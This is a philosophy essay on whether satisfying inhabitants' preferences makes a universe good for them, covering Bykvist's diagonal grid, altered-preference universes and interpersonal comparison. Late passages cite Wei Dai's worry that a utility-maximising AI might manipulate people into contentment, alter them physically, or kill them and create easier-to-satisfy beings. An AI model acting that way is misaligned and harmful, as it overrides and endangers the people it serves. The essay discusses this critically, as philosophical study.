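# Does satisfying its inhabitants' preferences make a universe good?

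## The view that a universe is good for someone when it satisfies that person's preferences

Philosophers use the word *well-being* for whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. On one leading account, a life goes well for someone when her preferences are satisfied, meaning that things are as she wants them to be. Suppose Marta and Ines live in the same fishing village. Marta wants to spend her days by the sea among people she has known since childhood, and she does. Ines wants to be a surgeon in a large city and will never become one. On the preference account, the same universe is good for Marta, who has what she wants, but not for Ines, who doesn't.

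On this view, a universe is good for an inhabitant if and only if it satisfies her preferences. An *inhabitant* is any being in a universe who has preferences about that universe or about its own life there. A universe satisfies a preference when what the inhabitant wants is actually the case. The "if" means that the universe is good for Marta as long as she gets what she wants. The "only if" means that no amount of beauty, justice or scientific progress makes the universe good for Ines unless she wants it.

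Hardly anyone gets everything she wants, so the definition needs a way to evaluate lives in which some preferences are satisfied and others are frustrated. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes two. A theorist can sum all the satisfactions and frustrations in a life, usually giving more weight to stronger desires, or can consider only the person's desires about her life as a whole, so that the best life is the one she most wants to lead. The two methods can rank lives differently, because a person may prefer a life with less preference satisfaction in it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If small satisfactions add up, the long life is better once it lasts long enough. Parfit doesn't believe it would be better,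 and he takes this as a reason to go by preferences about whole lives.

### Favouring a life

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, states the definition more strictly: a person's life in a world is good for her if and only if, in that world, she favours that life. A *world*, or "universe" in this debate, is a complete way things might be. Only the attitudes the person has while leading the life count. If Marta had studied abroad, she might have looked down on village life, but Bykvist holds that this is irrelevant to how good village life is for her when she leads it.

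To *favour* something is to have a positive attitude to it. Someone who favours a thing tends to work for it, to be glad when she thinks she has it, and to see it in a good light. Preferring one thing to another doesn't require a positive attitude to either. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they are neutral about the absence of a headache. Bykvist points out that if preferring were enough, every hour without a headache would bring a positive good, and a person could improve her life by acquiring anti-headache wants in order to satisfy them. Similarly, Ines may prefer the village to a prison without the village being good for her. So a universe must give her what she favours to count as satisfying her preferences, and sparing her something worse isn't enough. For anyone who distrusts talk of positive attitudes, Bykvist also shows how to define favouring by ranking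 alone. On this definition, a person favours a thing if she prefers it to something she is indifferent to.

Bykvist's formula applies to lives, so it has to be extended to cover universes. Few people have an attitude to a whole universe in all its detail, and many couldn't even conceive of one. So a universe is good for Marta derivatively, because it contains things that are good for her in a basic way. Hedonists must also treat a universe's goodness for someone as derivative, because they think only pleasure is good for a person in the basic way.

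Versions of this view also differ on whether the basic value lies in the thing wanted, here the life by the sea, or in the combination of Marta's wanting that life and having it. The difference is slight in Marta's case, but it grows once someone can create a preference as well as satisfy it.

### Good for someone and good overall

Something is good for someone when it makes that individual's life go well, and good overall when it is good without reference to any one individual's benefit. A cruel landlord who gets everything he wants may live in a universe that is good for him, but whether it is good overall that he does remains an open question. Heathwood (2010) explains that people confuse the two ideas because it is usually a good thing when someone gets something that is good for her. Welfarists go further and hold that only what is good for individuals makes a situation good, but understanding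 this claim still requires distinguishing the two ideas. Moral goodness is a third idea, since wicked people's lives sometimes go well.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense on its own. If I call pleasure my own good, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* replies that Moore assumes what he needs to prove, which is that plain "good" is the only notion we need. His paraphrases leave out that well-being is good *for* an individual. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. The preference view depends on Moore's being wrong, because if he were right, there would be no separate question of whether a universe is good for those who live in it.

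### Preference satisfaction and felt satisfaction

Suppose Paul wants a faithful wife more than almost anything else. His wife has a long affair but hides it so well that he dies content with his marriage. Paul had *felt satisfaction*, the experience of being content, but not *preference satisfaction*, because he wanted a faithful wife and didn't have one. On the standard preference view, the affair made his life worse for him even though he never knew about it.

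Parfit contrasts preference-hedonism with what he calls the Success Theory. Preference-hedonism counts only preferences about features of a person's life that the person could detect by introspection, so it is enough for Paul to believe that his wife is faithful. The Success Theory counts all his preferences about his own life, including the preference not to be deceived, so his belief must also be true. If a composer wants her songs to outlive her and they do, her preference is satisfied even though she will never feel satisfied by it. Some theorists don't want to count what happens after a person dies. Parfit thinks they can't consistently exclude it while counting Paul's deception, because death would only guarantee that Paul never finds out.

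Not every desire theorist goes this far. Heathwood discusses a version on which a satisfied desire benefits a person only if it enters or affects her awareness. On this version, distant and undiscovered events can't improve anyone's life, but the concealed affair doesn't harm Paul either. It also brings the view close to hedonism, its oldest rival. In *Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare*, Heathwood (2005) argues that the best desire theory and the best hedonism are the same theory, since pleasure itself consists in a kind of desire. If feeling content is what counts, a universe can be good for people who are wrong about almost everything in it, whereas preference satisfaction in the standard sense requires the universe to be the way they want it.

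### Three families of theories

Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that is still standard and that opens the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Hedonists hold that what makes someone's life happiest is best for her. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that what best fulfils her desires is best for her, and the preference view of universes belongs with these theories. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty.

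Paul's marriage shows how these theories differ. A simple hedonist thinks the concealed affair was not bad for him, since it never affected his experience. A desire theorist thinks it was bad for him because he wanted fidelity. An objective list theorist can think it was bad for him even if he would not have minded, because being betrayed is bad for people.

The last two agree about Paul as he was, which exposes a gap in the definition. If everyone who knew the facts wanted exactly the things on the objective list, "good for her if and only if she wants it" would be true on both theories. Parfit insists that the theories would still be distinct. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while an objective list theorist thinks people don't want it because it is bad for them. Since an objective list theorist could accept the "if and only if", the preference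 view must add that the universe is good for Marta *because* it satisfies her preferences.

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires, and Henry Sidgwick discussed a desire account of a person's good at length before rejecting it. The view took hold in the twentieth century, especially among economists. Pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare, whereas people's choices give some evidence of their preferences. Heathwood traces the change from A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 used desires as an indirect measure of states of mind, to later economists who took preference satisfaction to be well-being itself.

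### Which preferences count

People have preferences about their own lives and about the rest of the world. Suppose Marta wants to live by the sea, and also wants there to be life on planets thousands of light years away, which she will never hear of. If all her preferences count, a universe with that life is better for her than one without it, but if only preferences about her own life count, the distant planets make no difference to how well she fares, however much she cares about them.

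Parfit prefers the narrower view, which counts only preferences about one's own life, because a stranger's recovery that he never hears about would not make his own life go better. But it can be hard to tell which preferences are about one's own life. Parfit imagines himself as an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the narrow view implies that this isn't bad for him, because his wish that they do well is about their lives. If the children's lives instead go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, his wish to be a successful parent is frustrated, whether or not he ever learns of it, and that wish is about his own life. Parfit rejects the suggestion that the avalanche is also bad for the exile because he wants to live the life of someone whose children thrive, since this move would turn every preference into one about oneself. He compares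 it to saying that a man who cuts his cheek while shaving changes Confucius, because it is now true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut.

Heathwood worries that a restriction to self-regarding desires leaves out too much. Some people care about their team's winning as much as they care about anything in their own lives, and it seems wrong that a victory can't benefit them simply because the desire wasn't about them. A defender of the preference view has to decide whether to accept the restriction. That choice affects which universes are good for whom, but not whether the view is open to the objection about altered preferences, because a power that could make people want the lives they have could also make them want the rest of the universe to be as it is.

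Many defenders count only *idealised preferences*, those a person would have with full information and clear reasoning. Loeb (1995) quotes a well-known version from the American philosopher Peter Railton, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. The restriction is meant to exclude preferences like that of a person who wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she has become allergic to cherries. It also means that what is good for a person can differ from what she actually wants.

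### Reasons to accept the view

Much of the appeal of preference accounts comes from Railton's 1986 claim that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He called a theory on which her good might fail to engage her "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Someone who insists that all three are good for Ann, because work, family and faith are good for most people, ignores Ann herself. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so if a person's good must engage her, it is natural to look for it among the things she wants.

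This supports only half of the definition. Dale Dorsey's version of the requirement is that a thing is good for someone only if she takes a valuing attitude towards it, which leaves open whether valuing a thing and having it is enough. A theory on which friendship is good for exactly those who want friends, and counting grass is good for nobody, meets Dorsey's requirement too. Fanciullo also thinks Dorsey's version is too strong. Infants and dogs can't value things in the relevant sense, yet things are good for them. And on Dorsey's version, someone whose days were full of enjoyment, but who didn't value enjoyment, would be no better off than a person staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo instead requires only some positive feeling in connection with a supposed good, and he thinks hedonists and objective list theorists should accept this requirement, as should desire theorists. If he is right,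 Railton's thought counts against theories that imply Ann's job is good for her, but the preference view is only one of several theories consistent with it.

The preference view also appeals because it respects differing tastes. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi described "preference autonomy", the principle that an individual's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. On this principle, Marta's village and Ines's operating theatre have the same standing, and no expert ranks one above the other. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, calls this the view's harmony with democratic impulses, but warns that it weakens once defenders count only rational preferences, since poetry may then turn out to be better than pushpin. A theory of well-being also has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, so someone can hold a very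 élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to interfere with their choices. Respect for people's choices therefore supports the preference view less than it first appears to. A more modest point remains: different people do seem to benefit from different things, and the preference view readily explains why.

Heathwood's argument from unity seems to me the better one on this point. A contented monk, a surgeon and a fisherwoman may have no particular good in common, but each has the life she or he wants. Nearly everyone desires friendship and knowledge, which would explain why these look like objective goods. If someone had no interest in them at all, it is at least as plausible that they would do her no good as that they would. The view can also account for pleasure. If a pleasant experience is one that the person wants to be having, the view already covers it. If it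 is instead a distinctive feeling to which she might be indifferent, it is unclear why it should benefit her. The view also implies that people are better off with what they prefer to pleasure. Parfit recalls that Freud, near the end of his life, refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria, and on a preference account his life went better for it. Nozick's experience machine, a common objection to hedonism, doesn't apply as directly to this view. These points make desire a candidate for the common factor in good lives, but they don't prove that it is the only factor. Heathwood is explicit that the argument works only if the theory can meet the objections to it.

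The view also requires little metaphysics. To know whether a universe is good for Ines, we need to know only what she wants and what the universe is like, and neither is a fact about value. Parfit calls such accounts "purely descriptive". Heathwood notes that this suits naturalists well, since they might say that being beneficial to a person just is being an object of her desire. Philips thinks it makes preference satisfaction look like a default, because nobody has to defend truth, honour or tranquillity against competing values. He thinks defenders lose this advantage when they turn to rational preferences, because one may then ask why rationality deserves special standing and happiness or humour doesn't. But full information and valid reasoning are themselves matters of fact, and Sidgwick had already noticed that one can specify an idealised desire without any judgement of value. It is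 harder to explain why anyone would idealise preferences. If the reason is that some preferences are for the wrong things, as Philips suspects, then there is a standard of value independent of those preferences.

Another argument for this view starts from the claim that people have reason to do only what satisfies their desires. Everyone presumably has some reason to do what is in her own interest. These claims fit together if her interest lies in the satisfaction of her desires. The argument won't persuade those who reject the first claim, as many do.

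### Well-being and other values

The preference view is a form of subjectivism about well-being, since it makes what is good for a person depend on her attitudes. Subjectivism about value in general is a much broader thesis, on which beauty, justice and overall goodness also depend on someone's attitudes. A person can accept the first thesis and deny the second, for example by holding that Marta's good depends on what Marta wants but that cruelty is bad whatever anybody wants. Conversely, a subjectivist about value may think that every value judgement expresses the attitudes of the person who makes it, and still be a hedonist about well-being because he judges, by his own attitudes, that pleasure alone makes lives go well.

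Writers have not always distinguished what is good for someone from what is simply good. Spinoza held that we judge a thing good because we desire it, and Heathwood finds it unclear whether he meant well-being or plain value. Hobbes seems to reject the idea that anything is good simply and absolutely, so there is more reason to read him as talking about what is good for the individual. In *Facts and values*, Railton (2003) discusses the kind of value at issue when people dispute what someone's good consists in, and sets moral and aesthetic value aside. Tying a person's good to her desires does not make it a matter of opinion, because she can be mistaken about whether her desires are satisfied, as Paul was about his marriage. Zhuang (2025) describes Railton as a realist, for whom facts about non-moral value do not depend on what we think about them.

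The best-known objection to applying the preference view to whole universes is the equal-goodness objection. It concerns only what is good for the inhabitants, so a critic can raise it without taking a position on beauty or justice. If a universe is good for its inhabitants whenever it satisfies the preferences they have in it, then a universe whose inhabitants someone has altered to want whatever happens there seems as good for them as one in which unaltered people get what they want. Any universe could in principle have inhabitants who want it exactly as it is, so critics conclude that on the preference view every universe could count as equally good for its inhabitants.

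## The argument that all universes are equally good for their inhabitants

The equal-goodness objection concerns universes whose inhabitants want different things. If people wanted clean rivers in every universe, a preference theorist could rank universes by the state of their rivers without seeming strange. The problem arises when people's wants change along with the rivers. Bykvist uses a grid to separate changes in what people want from changes in their circumstances.

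### Bykvist's grid

Each row of the grid stands for a world in which a person holds her attitudes, and each column stands for a world those attitudes are about. The number in each cell shows how she feels about her life in the column's world when she lives in the row's world. A positive number means she favours that life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. Of two lives in the same row, she prefers the one with the higher number.

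One of Bykvist's examples is a philosopher who can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Suppose that in Oxford he would be neutral about academic life (0) and slightly averse to fiddling (−2), while in Sweden he would favour both academic life (6) and fiddling (8). It isn't obvious which set of preferences should determine which life is preferable.

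Bykvist looks only at the diagonal cells, where row and column stand for the same world, which show how the philosopher rates each life while leading it. Oxford gets 0 and Sweden gets 8, so the fiddler's life in Sweden is better for him, regardless of how he would have rated it in Oxford. This relies on Bykvist's principle of World-Bound Well-Being, which defines a good life as one that the person favours while leading it. On the grid, a life is good for someone exactly when its diagonal number is positive.

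The *diagonal comparison* applies the same idea to universes, ranking a universe higher the more its own inhabitants, as they are in it, favour it. Bykvist's grid makes some simplifying assumptions. It describes one person, whose attitudes stay the same throughout her life and whose possible lives are equally long. He also assumes that her preferences already pass whatever test a theorist wants to apply, such as being rational or autonomous. Extending the grid to universes requires the further assumptions that every universe has the same number of inhabitants and that the inhabitants of each agree with one another, so that a single number can represent them all.

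Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the rule to periods within one life. An adventurous youth is then better for someone than a quiet old age if she favours the youth more when young than she favours the old age when old. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that a young woman may care now about how her old age goes, and that it is arbitrary to ignore this when asking how well off she is while young. Her objection has less force against comparing universes, because a person's old age follows her youth, whereas universes are alternatives and only one of them is ever actual. Moreno finds the diagonal very intuitive when the other attitudes are merely counterfactual, like those of a person who enjoys grapes now but doesn't mind whether she has any in old age, when she will no longer like them.

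### Clean rivers and foul rivers

Consider three universes with the same people, who live beside rivers and drink from them. In A, the rivers are clean and people want them clean. In B, the rivers are foul and people still want them clean. In B*, the rivers are just as foul, but someone has altered the inhabitants so that they want foul rivers. B* is an *altered-value universe*, one whose inhabitants want what they have because someone changed their preferences to match it. With invented numbers, and the diagonal in bold, the grid looks like this:

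| Attitudes held in | towards A | towards B | towards B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | −6 | −6 |
| B | 8 | **−6** | −6 |
| B* | −6 | 8 | **8** |

The rows for A and B are identical because their inhabitants want the same thing, and the columns for B and B* are identical because their rivers are the same. Perhaps the people of A would dislike B* even more than B, since the idea of becoming people who love filth would horrify them. That would lower the number in row A, column B*, but it wouldn't change the diagonal.

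On the diagonal comparison, A and B* tie at 8 and B comes last at −6. The people of A and B* are alike only in being glad to live where they do, but each group would reject the other's universe with equal firmness.

Someone who wanted to help the people of B could clean the rivers, which leads to A, or alter the people, which leads to B*. Either way, the diagonal number rises from −6 to 8. Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that preferences in general can be satisfied either by changing the facts to fit them or by changing them to fit the facts. Preference utilitarians hold that an action is morally good when it maximises everyone's preference satisfaction. They usually think of changing the facts, but Zinke points out that nothing in their theory favours this over changing the preferences. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*,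 Wei Dai quotes someone who asked an online utilitarian community in 2007 whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences, if the aim is to make them and the universe coincide.

### The premises

The general argument has four premises:

1. A universe is good for its inhabitants to the extent that it satisfies the preferences they have in it.
2. For any state of the world, some coherent ranking puts that state at the top.
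3. The inhabitants of that state of the world could hold that ranking.
4. Universes that satisfy their inhabitants equally are equally good for them.

If all four are true, any state of the world could be as good for its inhabitants as any other.

A universe includes what its inhabitants want, so changing the wants of B's inhabitants would produce a different universe, B*. The term "state of the world" in the argument must therefore refer to the surroundings, meaning everything except the inhabitants' attitudes. B and B* have the same surroundings.

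The premise about rankings is hard to dispute. A coherent ranking gives every option a place, and someone who ranks clean rivers above muddy ones and muddy ones above foul ones also ranks clean above foul. If one option moves to the top and the others keep their order, the ranking remains coherent. Favouring foul rivers requires ranking them first and above something the person is indifferent to, and a coherent ranking can include that too.

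Bykvist observes that for any possible favouring of a life there is a possible disfavouring of the same strength, and vice versa. He uses this against the idea that a life's value depends on every logically possible attitude to it, since the attitudes seem to cancel out. A commenter on Wei Dai's post made the same point about utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. Every utility function has an opposite, so weighting them all equally produces no ranking. To rank universes by preferences, a theorist has to treat only some possible preferences as relevant, and the inhabitants' own are the natural choice.

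Bykvist uses a similar premise about equal satisfaction in his later paper, where he counts two periods as equally good for someone exactly when she favours each, while living it, to the same degree. A and B* are therefore equally good for their inhabitants only if the altered people want foul rivers exactly as much as the unaltered people want clean ones, and it is hard to say how anyone would measure that. But A is better for its inhabitants than B is for its own, whatever the exact numbers are, because the people of A favour their universe and the people of B disfavour theirs. Someone who distrusts the numbers can still say that A and B* are both good for their inhabitants, but cannot use the inhabitants' preferences to rank one above the other.

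On this premise, the worth of what people want also makes no difference. According to *endorsement theories*, something is good for a person when she favours it and it is worth favouring. An endorsement theorist who thinks clean rivers are more worth favouring than foul ones can say that A is better for its inhabitants than B*, even though both populations are equally satisfied. Bykvist allows for such a theory. His 2007 paper adds the proviso that the lives being compared are equally desirable objectively, and in 2022 he writes that a theory combining attitudes with objective value has much in its favour. So a critic who uses his grid to show that A and B* are equally good for their inhabitants relies on an assumption that Bykvist doesn't insist on.

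### Whether inhabitants could want whatever is the case

The premise that inhabitants could always hold the matching ranking is the most doubtful of the four. If Otto and Karl each want to be sole ruler of their country, no surroundings can satisfy both unless one of them changes what he wants. The argument allows for such a change, because it requires only that any given surroundings could have contented inhabitants. Zinke describes a couple who can afford only one honeymoon trip and are determined to go together. Ann wants the mountains and Ben wants the sea, so they can't both get what they want, but they could if a friend persuaded Ann to want the sea too. Similarly, Karl could come to want Otto to rule, though he would then no longer be a rival.

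Conflicts between preferences make the matching harder, because it has to work for everyone at once. Zinke treats a person's desire to torture a cat as a conflict like Ann and Ben's. To satisfy everyone while the torture went on, one would have to change the cat so that it wanted to be tortured, and it is far from clear that such a cat could exist.

Bad surroundings also tend to produce inhabitants who want to change them. People who drink from foul rivers fall ill and want to get better, and a species indifferent to starvation wouldn't have lasted long. For B* to score 8, whoever altered its people must have made them content with the illness as well as the water, and found a way to pass this contentment on to their children.

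These causes make B* improbable, and perhaps impossible to bring about by persuasion. Wei Dai's post imagines a superintelligent AI trying to satisfy everyone. One commenter suspected that there are strong limits to how far people can be persuaded, and another replied that the AI would then alter them physically. The argument about universes requires only that contented inhabitants of foul surroundings are possible, whether or not anyone could produce them.

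The argument also can't hold every physical fact fixed. If what people want depends on their brains, then fixing the physical state of every brain in B also fixes what its people want. So the surroundings that the argument holds fixed can't include brains. They also can't include much of people's behaviour, because people tend to work for what they favour. If the people of B spend every weekend hauling rubbish out of the river and despair when it comes back, they don't favour foul rivers. People who did would spend their weekends differently, and over time this would change their surroundings.

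Some minds may be impossible. Heathwood holds that pleasure consists in a kind of desire. If agony similarly consists partly in wanting an experience to stop, then nobody could be in agony without having a frustrated preference. Someone in agony might still favour her life as a whole, as Freud may have done when he refused painkillers, but it is hard to see how anyone could be fully satisfied with a life of constant agony. Other universes, such as one of thin gas, could not support life, so they have no inhabitants to satisfy. Bykvist excludes such cases from his grid by assuming that the person exists in every world on it and has an attitude to each of her lives.

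Another possible limit comes from preferences about preferences. The people of B might strongly want nobody to interfere with their love of clean rivers, so changing that love would frustrate this further preference. Zinke replies that one should change the higher preference first, or change all the preferences together if there is no highest one. She concedes that her reply fails for a preference that refers to itself, such as the preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, since nobody can change it without violating it. She thinks the satisfaction of all the other preferences could still outweigh that loss.

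These difficulties concern the act of altering people, so they don't arise for a universe whose people have always loved foul rivers. A critic might also object that altered preferences aren't autonomous and so shouldn't count. That would exclude B* from the comparison, but a universe with the same rivers and unaltered people who love them would still tie with A.

Bykvist doubts that full information and clear reasoning would lead everyone to want clean rivers, as a defender of idealised preferences might hope, because what a person would want if she knew all the facts still depends on her character. Information does change some attitudes. For example, a bachelor who wants to marry only if he would go on wanting to be married will lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. But ideals don't depend on future preferences in this way. Someone who wants to be an honest person in the future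 wants this even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. Agreement would be certain if ideal preferences were by definition the ones that track what is objectively desirable. But Bykvist says the preferences would then be redundant, because what is good for a person would simply be what is objectively desirable in her life.

So the premise is false if "any state of the world" is taken literally. It is much more plausible for surroundings in which minds can live, as long as the description leaves out the inhabitants' brains and behaviour and doesn't require constant suffering. These surroundings can include foul rivers, provided that the people who drink from them could be content with the effects.

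### How strong a conclusion follows

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that any surroundings could have inhabitants who are satisfied with them. The second is that universes are equally good for their inhabitants if those inhabitants are equally satisfied. The third, and strongest, is that all universes are equally good for their inhabitants.

The claim about matching follows from the premises about rankings, within the limits above. The claim about equally satisfied inhabitants is the fourth premise. Even together, these claims don't imply that all universes are equally good. B is a counterexample, because its people want clean rivers, don't have them, and rate their universe at −6. The possibility of altering these people doesn't change that, because they would then be living in B*. Inferring what is true from what could be true is like arguing that all owners love their houses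 because any house could have an owner who loved it.

If the equal-goodness objection is that the preference view makes every universe equally good, it is therefore mistaken. A preference theorist can say that the universe isn't good for Ines, who will never be the surgeon she wants to be, and that a universe full of people like Ines is worse for its inhabitants than one in which most people get what they want. On the diagonal comparison, this ranking stays the same whichever universe is actual.

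A critic can still correctly say that, if the view is right, surroundings alone don't determine how good a universe is for the people in it. Foul rivers would be bad for people who want clean ones, but people who want foul rivers would benefit from them as much as everyone else benefits from clean ones.

### Why the weaker conclusions trouble critics

Much of the unease comes from how the people of B would judge the two ways of helping them. By their original preferences, cleaning the rivers takes them from −6 to 8, whereas altering their preferences leaves them at −6, because they rate B* no higher than B. On the diagonal comparison, the two changes are equal improvements. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, objects to counting a change like the alteration as a benefit. When someone changes people's attitudes against their wishes, the supposed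 gain is a gain only by the attitudes that the change created.

Zinke describes an extreme version of the idea, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every preference the facts don't satisfy and then gives its users the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, they want it to be even. Once everyone is attached, existing beings have as much preference satisfaction as they can have, although nothing else in the world has improved. Preference utilitarians would apparently have a duty to plug everyone in. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, and she thinks it remains so even if the machine can only redirect existing preferences and not create new ones.

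She considers adding a rule that one should satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. The rule would favour cleaning the rivers of B over altering its people. But she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, since the reasons that come to mind concern autonomy or a person's identity, and on that theory only the amount of satisfaction matters. Someone who holds the preference view only as an account of well-being can object to the machine on other moral grounds, but still has to accept that its users are doing extremely well.

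Wei Dai raises a similar worry about an AI whose goal is to maximise the total utility of everyone who ever exists. It might raise the total without giving existing people what they want, either by persuading them to be more satisfied with the universe as it is or by killing them all and creating others who are easier to satisfy.

### Why some subjectivists accept them

Zinke tells readers who don't mind the machine that that's fine, and that the rest of her paper won't interest them. These readers can point out that A and B* are tied only in how good they are for their inhabitants, so they can accept the tie and still think it a pity that the rivers are foul.

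They also have an argument for it, since Bykvist connects the diagonal with what he calls the resonance constraint, which develops Railton's thought that something can't be good for a person if it leaves her indifferent. A period of someone's life resonates with her as she lives it only if she has a favourable attitude towards that period during it. By the same reasoning, the attitudes that matter for B* are those its inhabitants have towards B*, and they are glad to live there. The people of A find B* revolting, but they don't have to live in it. If their revulsion could make B* worse for its inhabitants, then the revulsion that the people of B* feel at clean water could make A worse for the people of A, and nobody who objects to B* wants to say that.

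This is a good reply to anyone who judges B* by the tastes of A. It doesn't show that B* is good for its people, because the constraint, like Railton's thought, supports only the "only if" half of the preference view. An endorsement theorist can accept the constraint and still deny that foul rivers are much good for anyone.

Everyday cases give the subjectivist some further support, because they make it plausible that people can benefit when their preferences change to fit the facts. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport, so that she comes to want a life she can have. A commenter on Wei Dai's post mentions the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it. But the teenager's case doesn't show that the people of B would gain as much from new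 preferences as from clean water, because someone could have cleaned B's rivers, whereas she could never have had the voice.

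## Comparing satisfaction between inhabitants who want different things

A, with its clean rivers, and B*, with its foul rivers and altered people, tie only if the two 8s on the diagonal are on the same scale. Bykvist doesn't assume this when he introduces his grid, and at first he leaves open whether anyone can say that one possible self favours her life more than another favours hers.

### What a ranking leaves out

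Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why a preference theorist has trouble finding a shared scale. The theory bases facts about well-being on people's preferences, and each person's preferences form a separate ranking. Marta ranks life in the village above life in the city, and Ines does the reverse. On this theory, Marta is better off in the village than she would be in the city. But neither woman's ranking of her own possible lives shows whether Marta in the village is better off than Ines in the city.

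Preferences among gambles add some information. Suppose Marta is indifferent between a guaranteed life on an inland farm and a coin toss between the village and the city. The farm then lies halfway between the village and the city for her. A theorist can record this by giving the city 0, the farm 5 and the village 10, or equally well by giving them 100, 150 and 200, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both record temperature. So someone could multiply all the numbers for the people of A by ten without misdescribing their preferences, and the tie at 8 would become 80 against 8. The economist Amartya Sen, among others, has also disputed whether preferences among gambles measure well-being even within a single life.

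Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons between people are plainly true. For example, they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and someone who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. The first example compares levels of well-being, and the second compares the sizes of changes in it. A hedonist can try to explain such facts by similarities between brains, and an objective list theorist by people's circumstances. A preference theorist has to explain them by people's preference rankings, or by something else about their preferences.

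Satisfaction in A and B* is no easier to compare just because they contain the same people, since these people have different rankings in each. Greaves and Lederman suggest that one could treat a person before and after a fundamental change of preference as two individuals. A method for comparing different people would then also work for one person whose preferences have changed in this way.

### Comparing favouring with disfavouring

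Bykvist finds it easy to compare someone who favours her life with someone who disfavours hers, and ranking A above B required only that comparison. He imagines a person who would detest both of two lives if she led the first, and would favour both if she led the second. Whichever life she leads, she is indifferent between them, so her rankings don't show whether she favours or disfavours them. If only rankings mattered, the two lives would be equally good for her, which Bykvist calls absurd.

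This account gives people a common zero but not yet a common unit, so it is harder to compare two people who both favour their lives. Bykvist replies that such comparisons are commonplace, as when someone says that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that if one defines favouring by ranking alone, comparing how much two people favour their lives means comparing how far each prefers her life to something she is indifferent to. Theorists who work only with preferences need to compare such differences too, he says, so his theory is no worse off than theirs. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how to make the comparison. If nobody can, he says, his theory still ranks lives when one is favoured and the other isn't.

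This fallback is less useful for whole universes, whose inhabitants rarely agree. Suppose nine tenths of the people in one universe favour it and the rest loathe it, while everyone in another universe is mildly pleased. Deciding which is better for its inhabitants taken together requires weighing the loathing of a few against the pleasure of many, and we can't do that if we know only who is above zero and who is below.

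### The zero-one rule

One way to get a common unit is to stipulate it. Under the *zero-one rule*, the worst outcome in each person's ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each person's preferences about gambles determine the scores in between. For example, an outcome scores 0.8 for someone if she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst.

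Suppose Nils is easily pleased and Clara is demanding, and there are only four homes in which either of them could live:

| Home | Nils | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Hut | 0 | 0 |
| Cottage | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| House | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Palace | 1 | 1 |

If Nils and Clara live in identical cottages, Nils scores 0.8 and Clara 0.1, which seems about right. If a house becomes free, moving there would raise Nils's score by 0.1 and Clara's by 0.2, so anyone who wants the largest total will give it to Clara.

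The results are stranger at the ends of the scale. Suppose Nils favours even the hut, while Clara disfavours everything except the palace. They both score 0 in the hut, although he is glad to live there and she hates it. The rule therefore discards the one comparison Bykvist found easy. They also tie at 1 in the palace, even if Nils hardly cares where he lives and Clara cares about it more than almost anything.

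A defender of the rule could reply that four homes are too few, and that Nils would score well above 0 in the hut if the list included being tortured. But the scores then depend on what else is on the list. Suppose we add a private island, which Clara prefers to the palace as strongly as she prefers the palace to the hut. Her scores halve, to 0.05 for the cottage and 0.5 for the palace. Nils thinks the island is no better than the palace, so his scores stay the same. Clara has fallen further behind him, though neither of their lives has changed. The defender can avoid this by always using the full list of possible outcomes, provided that each person has a best and a worst outcome on it.

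The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that preference accounts must still use the zero-one rule. If well-being is only preference satisfaction, a theorist can't appeal to how glad Nils feels or to whether palaces are worth wanting, and can compare people only by where each outcome falls in their own rankings. Two people who both have the outcome they rank highest are then equally well off, because neither could have her preferences better satisfied. Hausman didn't find the rule's comparisons of well-being credible, and he concluded that well-being isn't preference satisfaction.

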